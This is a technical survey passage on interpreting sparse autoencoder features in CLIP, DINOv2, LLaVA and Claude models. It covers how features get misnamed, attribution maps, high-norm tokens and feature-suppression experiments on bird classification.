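### Text features applied to image tokens

People have already trained and labelled autoencoders for many text-only language models. If those features kept their meaning when the language model became part of a VLM, their labels could be used on images at no extra cost. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tried this in a write-up that they describe as work in progress. They took autoencoders trained on the text-only model Gemma-2B and applied them to the image tokens of a LLaVA model built on Gemma-2B. The images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, with 100 images per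 class. For each class, they counted how many images shared a feature:

| Layer | Most common feature on dolphins | Images | Most common feature on clouds | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment | 30 | Possessive pronouns | 4 |
| 6 | A book title, *The Blue Zones* | 25 | Weather conditions | 24 |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research | 88 | Aerial activities | 62 |
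| 12 | Oceanic fauna and habitats | 77 | Divine creation and celestial glory | 92 |

The labels come from text, and by layer 10 many of them fit the images. But in layer 12, a feature labelled "cloud computing" appeared on 89 of the 100 cloud images. The model may have linked the pictures to the word "cloud" in all its senses. If so, the label was too narrow because the texts it was based on were mostly about technology. Another autoencoder, trained on an instruction-tuned version of the language model, had a feature for the word "cloud" in various contexts, which appeared on 80 cloud images.

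The counts measure coverage but give little information about selectivity. Chen and colleagues discarded features that occurred more than 1,000 times in the dataset, so a feature found on 88 dolphin images could still occur up to 912 times elsewhere. They also report that a simple classifier using the text features nearly matched the vision encoder's score on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that the features carry information about the images, but not that their labels are right, since a classifier can use a feature labelled "cloud computing" to recognise clouds.

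LLaVA's training usually changes the language model, which could alter what a text feature means. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by freezing CLIP and the language model Gemma-2-2B and training only a linear connection between them. They discarded features that fired on more than 5 per cent of the images or more than 0.5 per cent of the original text data. For each of 1,000 examples, they took the three remaining features that fired most strongly on the image tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of their text labels strongly matched something in the image.

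Matches rose steeply in the middle-to-late layers and levelled off around layer 18 of 26, where the autoencoder's reconstruction error on image tokens also levelled off. In earlier layers, the image tokens were unlike the text on which the autoencoder had been trained, so a text label does little to explain why a feature fires on them. Chen and colleagues found fitting labels in somewhat earlier layers, but they used a different model and chose their examples by hand. Requiring only one match among three labels is also a lenient standard, and such a match doesn't show that a particular feature fires on other images of the same thing.

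*Line of Sight* (2025) reports a stricter check. Human raters looked at the images and texts that activated a feature, and called the feature multimodal only if each set had a single meaning and the two meanings matched. Later layers had more of these features, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues.

Some comparisons of this kind don't measure firing on images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as "What is a clock?" without an image, then asked it to describe a photograph of a clock. Many of the same features were among the top 1 per cent both times. But the features for the photograph came from LLaVA's written response, which probably contained the word "clock", so the experiment may have compared text with text. Olson and colleagues call the result preliminary.

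### Spatial features after fine-tuning

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) looked for features that change when a language model learns to use images. They started with autoencoders for the text-only model Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on activations from LLaVA-MORE, a VLM built on that model, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Because each feature keeps its number, one can compare its direction before and after the further training.

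Naghashyar and colleagues selected features that met two conditions. A feature's "visual energy", its average squared activation when the model answers questions about images, had to exceed about 0.001. Its decoder direction also had to have rotated enough that the cosine between the old and new directions was among the lowest 25 per cent. About 5 per cent of more than a million features met both conditions, and the researchers describe these as features that prefer visual input.

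The measurements don't quite support that description. According to the paper's appendix, visual energy covers only the text tokens, because the autoencoders were trained on those alone. Image tokens were left out because autoencoders trained on them reconstructed them less well and rotated heavily in the early layers, which makes individual features hard to follow. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which uses a similar method, adds that text tokens pick up image content through attention. But a feature that fires on the word "where" in every question would also have high visual energy. Showing that a feature prefers images would require comparing its activation on the same questions with and without the image.

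To find features for spatial relations, Naghashyar and colleagues compared how often each feature fires per token on ordinary questions and on questions with words such as "left" or "behind". They summarised the difference partly with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p_spatial / (1 − p_spatial)] / [p_ordinary / (1 − p_ordinary)]

A feature that fires on 0.9 per cent of tokens in spatial questions and 0.1 per cent in ordinary ones has an odds ratio of about 9. A feature that responds to the word "left" would also score highly, since the spatial questions were chosen for containing such words. The team therefore replaced the questions with neutral prompts such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image" and kept the features that still fired. This rules out features that need a word like "left", but "positions" is also a spatial word, so a feature that responds to questions about location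 could still fire.

They then removed individual features' directions from the text tokens and tested the model on Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a dataset about spatial relations in images. Six of the features with large effects were:

| Relation | Drop in VSR accuracy (points) | Drop on general questions (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 15.5 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Across from | 12.8 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
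| Below | 11.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| At the right side of | 10.2 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| Left of | 9.1 | 0.4 | 9.1 |
| Beside | 8.0 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

Removing random features from the same layers changed VSR accuracy by less than 3 points. Each test used the relation that the feature responded to most strongly, and some relations had few examples. "Across from" had 94, so its drop amounts to about 12 answers.

The results are good evidence that the model uses these features to answer spatial questions. They don't show whether the "above" feature represents the word in the question or the arrangement in the picture, because removing either from the text tokens could lower accuracy. Keeping the question the same and moving the lamp from above the table to below it would help distinguish these possibilities. The feature's firing should change if it represents the arrangement but not if it represents the word.

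## Features that fire on unexpected inputs

A "hen" feature that fires on a photograph of a lamp may have the wrong name, but one surprising photograph can't establish this. There are four common explanations. The feature may respond to a broader concept than its name suggests, such as rounded shapes on thin supports, which would include both hens and lamps. It may be polysemantic and respond to two unrelated things. It may respond to something that often appears with hens in photographs, such as straw, a caption or a photo agency's watermark, and that is also in the lamp photograph. Or the firing may be weak noise.

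These explanations predict different heatmaps and statistics:

| Explanation | Expected heatmap | Expected statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Broader concept | Covers the hen in one image and the lamp in the other | Strong firing on many related things, and a frequency well above the share of images with hens |
| Polysemantic feature | Covers the hen in one image and the lamp in the other | Strong firing on two separate groups of images and little in between |
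| Something that accompanies the concept | Covers the straw, caption or watermark in both images | Frequent firing on straw without hens, rare firing on hens without straw |
| Weak noise | Covers a few scattered patches with no common content | Activations far below those on hens, most of which disappear under a higher threshold |

When a feature fires on both hens and lamps, heatmaps can't show whether it represents a broader concept or is polysemantic. A useful test is to show the model things that fit the broader description but resemble neither hens nor lamps, such as wine glasses and mushrooms. If the feature fires on those too, the broader name gains support. Without such a test, the name is only a guess, because people can nearly always find something two pictures have in common.

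Ordinary photographs are often enough to show that a feature responds to something that accompanies the concept, if someone first sorts them by whether that thing is present. Suppose a "hen" feature fires on 78 of 100 photographs of hens. The hens are on straw in 80 of the 100 photographs, and the feature fires on 76 of those but on only 2 of the other 20. It also fires on 90 of 100 photographs of straw without hens. The right name for the feature is "straw", and it fired on 78 per cent of the hen photographs because most of them included straw. The heatmap should also highlight the straw, though it is less dependable in later layers, where attention has mixed information between patches.

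Weak noise is the easiest explanation to give for an unexpected activation and the easiest to misuse, because it can be used to dismiss any counterexample. It needs its own evidence from sampling the feature's activation bands.

### Written words and watermarks

PatchSAE's "MILK" feature fires when the written word appears in an image. Lim and colleagues identified the feature from its reference images. Someone who saw the word printed on packaging might label the feature "milk carton" and then be surprised when it fires on a shop sign. A heatmap could help separate the lettering from the carton if the letters are large enough to occupy their own patches, but it could not show whether the feature responds to this word or to large printed capitals in general. To test that, one could try images of "SILK" and "MILL", the word "MILK" on a T-shirt, and a glass of milk with no lettering nearby.

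Features like this matter because written words can override what a picture shows. In a typographic attack, someone writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else, and CLIP classifies the photograph as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues looked for the features involved by adding text to every picture in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They kept the features whose average activation differed by more than 1 between the pictures with and without added text, then added every feature whose direction had a cosine above 0.2 with one of those. This gave 495 of 49,152 features, or about 1 per cent. Setting all 495 to zero raised accuracy from 54 to 79 per cent on one set of attacks and from 63 to 67 per cent on another.

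The comparison is well designed, because each picture is its own control. But the 1 per cent figure isn't a count of features that fire on text. Directions with a cosine of 0.2 are about 78 degrees apart, so some of the 495 may have little to do with writing. The method can also miss features for particular words. If the added words were spread evenly over 100 class names and a feature fired only on "tiger", with an activation of 20, its average activation would rise by only 0.2. The activation test therefore favours features that respond to almost any writing, or to the sharp edges that writing adds to a photograph. Pasting in meaningless shapes of the same size would help to distinguish features that respond to writing from those that respond to edges.

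Watermark features turned up in a search that didn't start from text at all. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained a TopK autoencoder with 30,000 features on the CLS token of CLIP's last layer, using ImageNet images. They looked for features that fire strongly but fit none of the names in a long list. For each feature, they averaged the vectors of its most strongly activating images, using a separate CLIP-type model, and scored every name in the list:

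score = cos(average image vector, name) − cos(average image vector, empty prompt)

Subtracting the empty prompt's cosine removes the similarity that the images have to any text. If the average vector has a cosine of 0.21 with "envelope" and 0.20 with the empty prompt, the score is only 0.01, so "envelope" explains almost nothing. The names came from the classes of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Dreyer and colleagues kept features with low scores and an average activation above 3 on the 20 images that activated them most.

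The unexpected features in CLIP ViT-L/14 include one for watermarks (number 5581), one for image captions (1149) and one for the character "O" or "0" (9941). Others respond to car logos, electronics brands, clip art and maps or outlines of US states. These features are unexpected only in the sense that the list of names had no match for them. Feature 5581 would have been unremarkable if the list had included the word "watermark". The published examples give each feature's average activation on its strongest images but not its firing frequency, so they show that such features exist but not how many photographs they affect.

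A watermark feature is easy to misname when the watermark appears mostly with one subject. If one agency supplied most of a dataset's hen photographs, a feature for its watermark would have hens in nearly all its reference images. A patch-level heatmap would usually expose the mistake, since a logo in the corner occupies different patches from the hen. A faint pattern printed across the whole picture would be harder to spot. Dreyer and colleagues' autoencoder gives no heatmap, so the alternative is to count how often the feature fires on the agency's photographs of other subjects.

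### Brazil, lamps and crashes

The "Brazil" features in CLIP and DINOv2 show two ways of testing a name. CLIP's feature 6909 fires on Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the tile pattern of the Copacabana promenade. These share almost no shapes or colours, so a purely visual explanation is unlikely. Stevens and colleagues then tried near misses, which are images that share much with the named thing but lack what defines it. The feature did not fire on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag, which counts against "South America", "famous places" and "flags" as names. A feature for Germany did similarly well. It fires on the Brandenburg Gate, the national football shirt and Oktoberfest, but not on landmarks or sporting events from elsewhere in Europe.

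DINOv2's counterpart feature, 9823, whose strongest ImageNet images showed lamps, failed a different kind of test, which examined a second set of images.

Because the feature came from a search among 24,576 features, it may have matched the Brazilian pictures by chance. If 1,000 of those features each fired on 40 per cent of all photographs, whatever the subject, about 26 of them would fire on all four pictures in a given set.

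It is unclear from the lamps which of the four explanations applies. The feature may respond to something visual that lamps share with the Brazilian pictures, or it may be polysemantic. ImageNet also has classes for lamps but none for Brazil, so even a good "Brazil" feature might respond to little there. Comparing the activations would test this last explanation. If the Brazilian pictures reach 10 and the lamps reach 9, the name is wrong. If the lamps reach only 1.5, ImageNet was a poor place to look. Stevens and colleagues present example pictures without firing rates, so their evidence supports the contrast between the two models less firmly than a count would.

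Another CLIP feature, 20652, fires on photographs of car accidents and crashed planes and on cartoons of crashes. Here the unexpected inputs, the cartoons, strengthen the case for calling it a crash feature, because a feature for photographic detail or a particular kind of debris should not fire on them. The closest feature that Stevens and colleagues could find in DINOv2 did not fire reliably on all the same examples, and its strongest ImageNet images did not show crashes. They suggest that CLIP learned from captions to group pictures that look different but mean the same, and that DINOv2 had no way to learn this. The explanation is plausible, though the two models also differ in their training images and methods.

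Stevens and colleagues interpret 20652 as an abstract representation of "accident", but they also report that it fires on damaged metal in general. Cars in cartoon crashes usually have dents too. "Damaged metal, photographed or drawn" therefore fits the published examples about as well as "crash". The two names make different predictions for other images:

| Test image | "Crash" | "Damaged metal" |
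|---|---|---|
| A crushed drinks can | Does not fire | Fires |
| A cyclist falling from an undamaged bicycle | Fires | Does not fire |
| A wooden boat smashed on rocks | Fires | Does not fire |
| An intact car parked against a wall | Does not fire | Does not fire |

The last row tests whether the feature responds to cars close to other objects, which neither name describes. If the feature fired on the can, the bicycle and the boat, the concept would be broader than either name, perhaps "physical mishap".

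### From code to hidden cameras

An early case of unexpected firing came from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that also accepts images. A 2024 Anthropic report in the Transformer Circuits Thread described autoencoders that were trained only on text but whose features also fired on relevant images. One feature responded to discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program or computer. It also fired on pictures of hidden cameras, concealed audio recorders, jewellery with a USB drive inside, and advertisements for devices that secretly record what someone types. A feature for insecure code fired on pictures of people getting past security measures.

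Because the autoencoder was not trained on images, the connection between these pictures and the text must already have been in the model. The concept seems broader than "backdoor in code" and closer to "concealed access or surveillance". But the published pictures are all ones that activate the feature, so they don't show how it responds to a security camera in plain view or to ordinary jewellery. If it fired on every camera, "surveillance equipment" would be a better name, and the link with software backdoors would look less subtle.

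The team tested a feature for code errors more thoroughly. They first noticed it when it fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python. It fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, which ruled out spelling mistakes in general. It also fired on a division by zero, where nothing is misspelled, so it was not limited to misspellings in code. The team named the feature "errors in code" based on these tests, since the original misspelling was not enough to support that name.

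In the same work, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fires most strongly on references to the bridge and more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A language model graded about 1,000 activations for several such features and rated all the strong ones as highly consistent with the features' names. Weaker activations were less consistent, but the weak firings on other landmarks were clearly not random. Weak firing can therefore come from a broader concept whose central case is the named thing.

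Dreyer and colleagues studied 17,455 features in CLIP ViT-L/14 and measured how visually similar each feature's top images were to one another. Features that fired more strongly on their top 20 images tended to have more similar images, with a correlation of 0.75, and most features scored low on both measures. This gives a reason to distrust a feature that never fires strongly. But because the comparison is between features, it doesn't show that the weak firings of a strong feature are noise.

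Features can also fire on an image for reasons unrelated to its particular content. The Anthropic team found features that fired strongly on many different images. To remove them, the team discarded every feature active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining feature on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was then the one for the bridge. Filtering with an unrelated control image is an easy precaution, although a single control image can also remove a feature that responds to something both pictures contain.

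### Eyes in drawings made of text

A language model can encounter pictures as text. ASCII art arranges characters into a drawing, and SVG is code that describes a drawing as circles, lines and other shapes. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that fires on the eyes of an ASCII face, the circles that form the eyes of an SVG face, and descriptions of eyes in several languages. They removed all comments from the drawings, so the word "eye" could not have caused the firing on them.

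Tarng and colleagues then varied the context. The feature did not fire on the character "@" alone, but it did once a few earlier lines had established the top of a head. In the SVG drawing, it fired on a black circle for an eye only after a larger circle for the face. When they moved the eyes before the rest of the face, the feature stopped firing, even though the finished drawing could look much the same. A language model reads from beginning to end, so it had not yet processed the face at that point in the code. The feature fires at the circle, but part of the cause is elsewhere in the input, as can also happen with a heatmap on a vision transformer.

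Tarng and colleagues found an unexpected firing when they studied an SVG drawing of a dog in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A "mouth" feature fired most strongly on one of the curves that form the dog's mouth. After they moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code, the feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar, and the firing continued to the bell. The collar is a rounded red rectangle, which could well be a mouth in another drawing, and it was now the nearest suitable shape to the eyes. Tarng and colleagues leave open which of these matters. Changing the collar's colour and position one at a time would separate the two explanations.

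The inputs were all text, so the results don't establish that the same features fire on photographs, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. For image features, the work is useful mainly for its method. When the "mouth" feature fired on the collar, which raised a question about its name, the drawing could be rearranged line by line to test that name. This is much harder to do with a photograph.

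### Surprising contributions to an answer

Looking for unexpected firings by hand is slow. Dreyer and colleagues automated part of the work by asking where a feature contributes to CLIP's answer more than usual. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vector of each class name. If y is the similarity for one class and a is a feature's activation, the feature's contribution is approximately:

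R = a × ∂y/∂a

The second factor is the rate at which y changes as a changes, so R estimates how much the similarity would fall if a were zero. For each class, Dreyer and colleagues calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of R over roughly 200 training images. They then took images from other classes that CLIP nonetheless matched well with the class name, and calculated:

z = (R − μ) / σ

Features were flagged when their contribution to a class was more than 3 standard deviations above its average (z > 3). Suppose a feature for building sites contributes 0.001 on average to the class "crane" on photographs of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If it contributes 0.011 on a photograph of a construction crane, its z is 5 and it is flagged.

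The team inspected the flagged features and found more than 220 failures of four kinds. Some involved words with two meanings, such as "crane". Others involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", where an image may match only part of the name. The rest came from text in the image and from things that often appear with a class.

A feature can make an unexpected contribution even when it fires on what its name predicts. In the crane example, the building-site feature fires on a building site, and its contribution is surprising because "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. Renaming the feature "cranes of all kinds" because of this contribution would make a good name worse. The z score can also flag tiny contributions from rare features, because μ and σ are close to zero when a feature almost never fires on the images used to set the expectation. Human inspection is therefore essential to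 the method.

In one of the clearest cases, Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors of a medical CLIP model to separate melanomas from other skin lesions. Two influential features responded to a red or pink tint in the image, and redness made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma. When the team made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, while accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent.

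The result is strong evidence that the classifier relied on colour. Redness in the lesion itself can be a sign of some melanomas, so it matters medically whether the feature responds to the lesion or to the skin around it. Dreyer and colleagues describe the tint as a background artefact. A patch-level autoencoder could have helped to check this by showing whether the feature fires on the lesion, the surrounding skin or both.

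### Choosing test images

Finding counterexamples requires looking beyond the images that activate the feature most strongly. With labelled data, one can look for a pattern among the images without a hen label on which a "hen" feature fires most strongly. Some will contain hens that nobody labelled. Images of hens on which the feature stays at zero are just as useful, because they may all lack straw or all show brown birds.

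Near-miss test images should differ from the named thing in one respect at a time. For a feature named "hen", a duck in the same farmyard tests whether the kind of bird matters, an empty farmyard tests whether the setting alone makes the feature fire, and a painted hen tests whether the feature needs a photograph. A picture of a submarine tests almost nothing, because the feature probably won't fire on it even if the name is wrong.

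The number of near misses matters as well as their quality. If a feature stays silent on every image in a random sample of a certain kind, the highest true firing rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent level, is:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Here n is the number of images. The limit is 78 per cent with 2 images and 5 per cent with 60. Testing only one Argentine flag and one view of Machu Picchu would therefore not rule out a "Brazil" feature that fires on many other South American scenes. Hand-picked images aren't a random sample, so the limits are only a guide.

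A second dataset gives a feature different images to fire on. ImageNet's photographs mostly centre on one object from a fixed set of classes, so a feature for a country or a written word may have few good examples there. When a feature's top images change from one dataset to another, researchers should use the activations to interpret the change, as with the lamps.

A counterexample often suggests a better name, such as "straw" instead of "hen" or "damaged metal" instead of "crash". The images that suggested the new name can't confirm it, because someone chose the name to fit them. The new name needs to be tested on its own near misses, using images nobody consulted when choosing it.

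## Experiments on the image and on the feature

Heatmaps, firing counts and overlap scores can't distinguish causation from correlation, so researchers also run experiments. They change the image to find out what makes a feature fire, and they test how the feature affects the model's output by changing the feature itself. Neither result can be inferred from the other, since a feature that responds to straw could still determine whether the model answers "hen".

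### Why the strongest patch can lack the cause

Self-attention gives each patch a weighted average of values from other patches, so a feature can fire on a patch because of content somewhere else. Suppose a photograph shows spilled pills, a frowning face and some bare floor. In the direction that a certain feature reads, the pills have a value of 8, the face has a value of 6 and everything else has zero. The feature's activation is the amount by which a patch's total exceeds 4:

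| Patch | Attention to the pills | Attention to the face | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Pills | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Face | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0 |

The heatmap shows activation only on the floor. Removing the pills lowers the floor's total to 2.4, and removing the face lowers it to 4.0. Either change stops the feature from firing, so it needs both the pills and the face, even though it doesn't fire at the location of either. A real encoder also keeps each patch's own vector and repeats the mixing over many layers, which gives the peak more chances to move away from its cause.

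### Tracing an activation back to the image

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature that behaves like this one and call it "Despair". In their example, the feature activates most strongly on a patch of bare floor in the background, but they report that it fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together.

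Han and colleagues found the pills with a method called CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation), which uses an attribution method to score how much each input patch contributed to the feature's activation. The scores form a map of the activation's effective receptive field. They mainly used AttnLRP, which divides the activation among the inputs that produced it, working back through the autoencoder's encoder and then through each layer of the vision transformer, including the attention steps. They also tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and KernelSHAP (which hides different sets of patches and estimates each patch's share of the change in activation).

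Han and colleagues studied the encoder CLIP ViT-L/14, using a separate Matryoshka autoencoder for each layer, trained on 500 million ImageNet patches. Attribution maps often differed from the ordinary heatmaps. One feature that looked like a detector for open mouths also depended on eyes and a nose, so they describe it as "roaring face".

An attribution score is still only an estimate of a cause. To check the estimates, Han and colleagues ran an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches from the original in ranked order, and recorded how quickly the feature's activation recovered. A good ranking puts the patches that matter first. In the example with the pills, the test might go like this for a feature that reaches 10 on the full photograph:

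| Regions added so far | Attribution order: pills, face, floor, wall | Heatmap order: floor, wall, pills, face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Average, as a share of 10 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The average in the last row approximates the area under the insertion curve, the usual summary score. Han and colleagues found that attribution rankings recovered the activation much faster than heatmap rankings across the layers they tested, and AttnLRP did best. Attribution gave a modest improvement even for features whose heatmaps already covered the right object.

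This is the best direct evidence that an ordinary heatmap can highlight the wrong part of an image, because the test changes the image instead of only observing it. But a few patches on a blank canvas, with hard edges and almost no context, are very unlike the ordinary pictures CLIP learned from. A feature may respond to those edges, or stay inactive because the scene is missing. The test also shows which patches are enough to restore the activation, but not which are necessary. Deleting patches from the full photograph in the same order would test whether they are necessary, and filling the gaps with plausible background would avoid the blank squares.

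Four versions of one photograph could test the claim about "Despair" more directly: pills and a frowning face, pills and a neutral face, a frowning face without pills, and a neutral face without pills. If the feature needs the combination, it should fire only on the first. If it also fires on the second and third, but more weakly, it adds up signs of distress and doesn't need both.

Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand to estimate how common such features are. They marked a feature as non-local when its strongest patches didn't match the area highlighted in the attribution map. The few non-local features before layer 9 all fired only on the CLS token. The share of non-local features was highest at layer 22, at about 14 per cent. Many of those in late layers stood for abstract or composite things, such as "knight in armour" or "three".

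The share grows with depth, probably because each layer mixes in more of the image. The 14 per cent figure is rough. Even if the 100 features are a random sample, a count of 14 is compatible with a true share of about 9 to 22 per cent. The sample may not be random. In one common design of the Matryoshka autoencoder, the features at the start of the dictionary have to reconstruct the vector on their own and tend to be more general than the rest. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that the marking is subjective. Checking every feature on many images takes far more computation than drawing heatmaps, because each map requires a forward and a backward pass through the model.

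### Long vectors on empty background

Misplaced activations are more common on some patches than others. In many vision transformers, a few patches, called high-norm or outlier tokens, have far longer vectors than the rest and often lie on plain background such as sky or a wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues described them in 2023 and proposed that the model reuses patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image. To fix this, they trained the model with a few extra vectors, called registers, that belong to no place in the image and can hold this information instead.

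Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the work on more models. For each image, they gave a simple classifier a single vector and asked for the ImageNet class. With OpenCLIP-B, an openly trained CLIP model, the results were:

| Vector given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLS token | 75.8% |
| A high-norm patch | 69.5% |
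| An ordinary patch | 59.2% |

A high-norm vector on a patch of sky therefore carries more information about the subject of the photograph than an ordinary patch's vector does, even though many ordinary patches lie on the subject. Reconstructing a patch's pixels from its vector was also less accurate for high-norm patches, with an error of 984 against 573 for ordinary ones. The evidence that high-norm patches lose information about their position is less clear in this model. A classifier predicting a patch's position was off by an average of 6.4 patches for high-norm patches and 3.9 for ordinary ones, but it found the exact position slightly more often for the high-norm ones (8.2 against 6.8 per cent). Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm patches in small models as well as large ones, and they consider the cause unknown.

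In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) identified part of the mechanism. They traced the long vectors in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to the small network in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the patches whose vectors became long. They took a handful of these "register neurons", copied each one's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector then appeared at the chosen patch. They could also arrange several in the shape of a heart. Moving all the long vectors to an extra token outside the image left CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (its accuracy without further training) unchanged at 71.3 per cent.

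Jiang and colleagues also showed that a patch loses its own content when it becomes high-norm. In a set of about 1,000 typographic attacks, the written word caused CLIP to misclassify the image 50.5 per cent of the time. After they moved the high-norm vectors onto the patches containing the writing, the rate fell to 7.5 per cent, about the same as when they covered the writing in the image (7.6 per cent).

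This matters for naming features because a feature for "kitchen" could peak on a blank wall if the wall's patch stores information about the scene. A map of vector lengths beside the heatmap would show whether the peak falls on a long vector. A sharper test would use register neurons to move the long vector to another patch. If the feature's peak follows it, the wall was not the reason the feature fired. The insertion test has the same problem, since long vectors tend to appear in uniform areas such as a mostly blank canvas.

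Researchers still dispute what the long vectors contain. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to both kinds of token in DINOv2. Features from registers fell into high-level categories of meaning, but features from high-norm patches mostly concerned background structure and texture. A VLM named the features by describing the patches on which each one fired most strongly. This method is particularly weak for high-norm patches because they lie on plain background, so a description of what is visible there will mention background and texture whatever information the vector holds. The team also projected the activations into CLIP's space and found a similar division, which is better evidence because it relies less on what the patches show. Attribution maps for these features would help settle the dispute.

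### Shifting the image by one patch

*Beyond Semantics* presents an automatic way to look for features that depend on distant content. It examines a feature's "information scope," meaning how much of the image the feature draws evidence from. A feature named "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to a bit of fur.

The test enlarges the photograph to one patch wider and taller than the encoder's input, then takes two input-sized crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. For ViT-B/16, the crops share a block of 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels. They differ only in the positions of those patches and in a thin border outside the block. If a feature responds to what is in a patch, its heatmap over the shared block should barely change between crops.

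The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) measures the change. Each heatmap is first scaled to add up to 1. The earth mover's distance is then the smallest total distance by which one would have to move activation to turn one map into the other. The CDS divides it by the diagonal of the shared block and averages over the five images that activate the feature most strongly:

CDS = average of (earth mover's distance / diagonal)

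The diagonal of the 13 × 13 block is 13√2, or about 18.4. A feature that stays on the same hen scores zero. If all of a feature's activation moves from one patch to another 6 rows and 8 columns away, the distance is 10 and the score is 10/18.4, or 0.54.

In three CLIP encoders, most features had low scores, and the rest formed groups at higher scores. For each encoder, the paper sets a cut-off between the low-scoring group and the others, and classes features above it as unstable. These make up 29 per cent of features in ViT-B/16, 15 per cent in ViT-L/14 and 32 per cent in the version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. The ViT-L/14 figure is close to the 14 per cent that Han and colleagues report for the same architecture, but the two figures come from different layers and criteria, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

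The unstable features activate much more strongly on patches with long vectors. In ViT-L/14, the group's average activation was 172 on these high-norm patches and 2.7 on other patches. For the stable features, the averages were 25 and 52. A longer vector alone would tend to raise activation in both groups, so the contrast is good evidence that high-norm patches contain different information. The long vectors also often changed position when the image moved by a single patch.

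To see what the two groups contribute, the researchers subtracted each group's part of the reconstruction from the patch vectors and trained new simple classifiers on what was left. For ViT-L/14, with scores for recognising the image's class and for outlining objects in ADE20K:

| Patch vectors | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.8% | 26.7 |
| Without the unstable features | 81.3% | 26.4 |
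| Without the stable features | 78.3% | 13.9 |

Outlining objects clearly depends on the stable features, but this encoder has almost six times as many of them as features in the other group, so subtracting them removes much more. The results for recognising classes also vary. Removing the stable features raised accuracy from 80.7 to 82.9 per cent in the version with larger images.

The CDS is useful as a warning, since an unstable heatmap gives little information about location. A low score is harder to interpret, because a feature that always peaks on a hen's head but needs the whole body to fire would be stable and so count as local. So would a position detector that fires at one fixed place in the grid. Its peak moves by one row and one column relative to the picture, which gives a score of only 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.14. A high score is also ambiguous, because it may mean that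 a feature gathers information from the whole image, but a feature that fires more or less at random would also score high. For the paper's own examples of unstable features, the images that activate them most strongly often have little in common.

### Suppressing one feature

The experiments so far ask what makes a feature fire. To find out what the model does with a feature, Stevens and colleagues change the feature and leave the image alone. Their procedure has six steps:

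1. Encode the activation vector x into features z, and reconstruct it as x̂ = Dz + c.
2. Calculate the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change the activation of the chosen feature, which turns z into z′.
4. Reconstruct the vector from the changed features.
5. Add the error e back, which gives x′.
6. Run the rest of the model on x and on x′, and compare the outputs.

The fifth step matters because no autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly. Without it, the output could change merely because the reconstruction is poor. With it, everything cancels except the chosen feature. If dⱼ is the feature's direction, the result is:

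x′ = x + (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

Setting the feature to zero therefore subtracts zⱼdⱼ from the vector and leaves the rest of it as it was.

Stevens and colleagues tried this on bird photographs with an autoencoder on layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16. A simple classifier, trained on the final CLS token, named one of 200 species and was right 79.9 per cent of the time. They selected the wing of a Blue Jay, found a feature whose strongest images suggested "blue feathers", and suppressed it. The classifier's answer changed to Clark's Nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They give three more examples of the same kind:

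| Bird in the photograph | Name of the suppressed feature | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Jay | Blue feathers | Clark's Nutcracker |
| Tropical Kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray Kingbird |
| Canada Warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's Warbler |
| Purple Finch | Red feathers | Field Sparrow |

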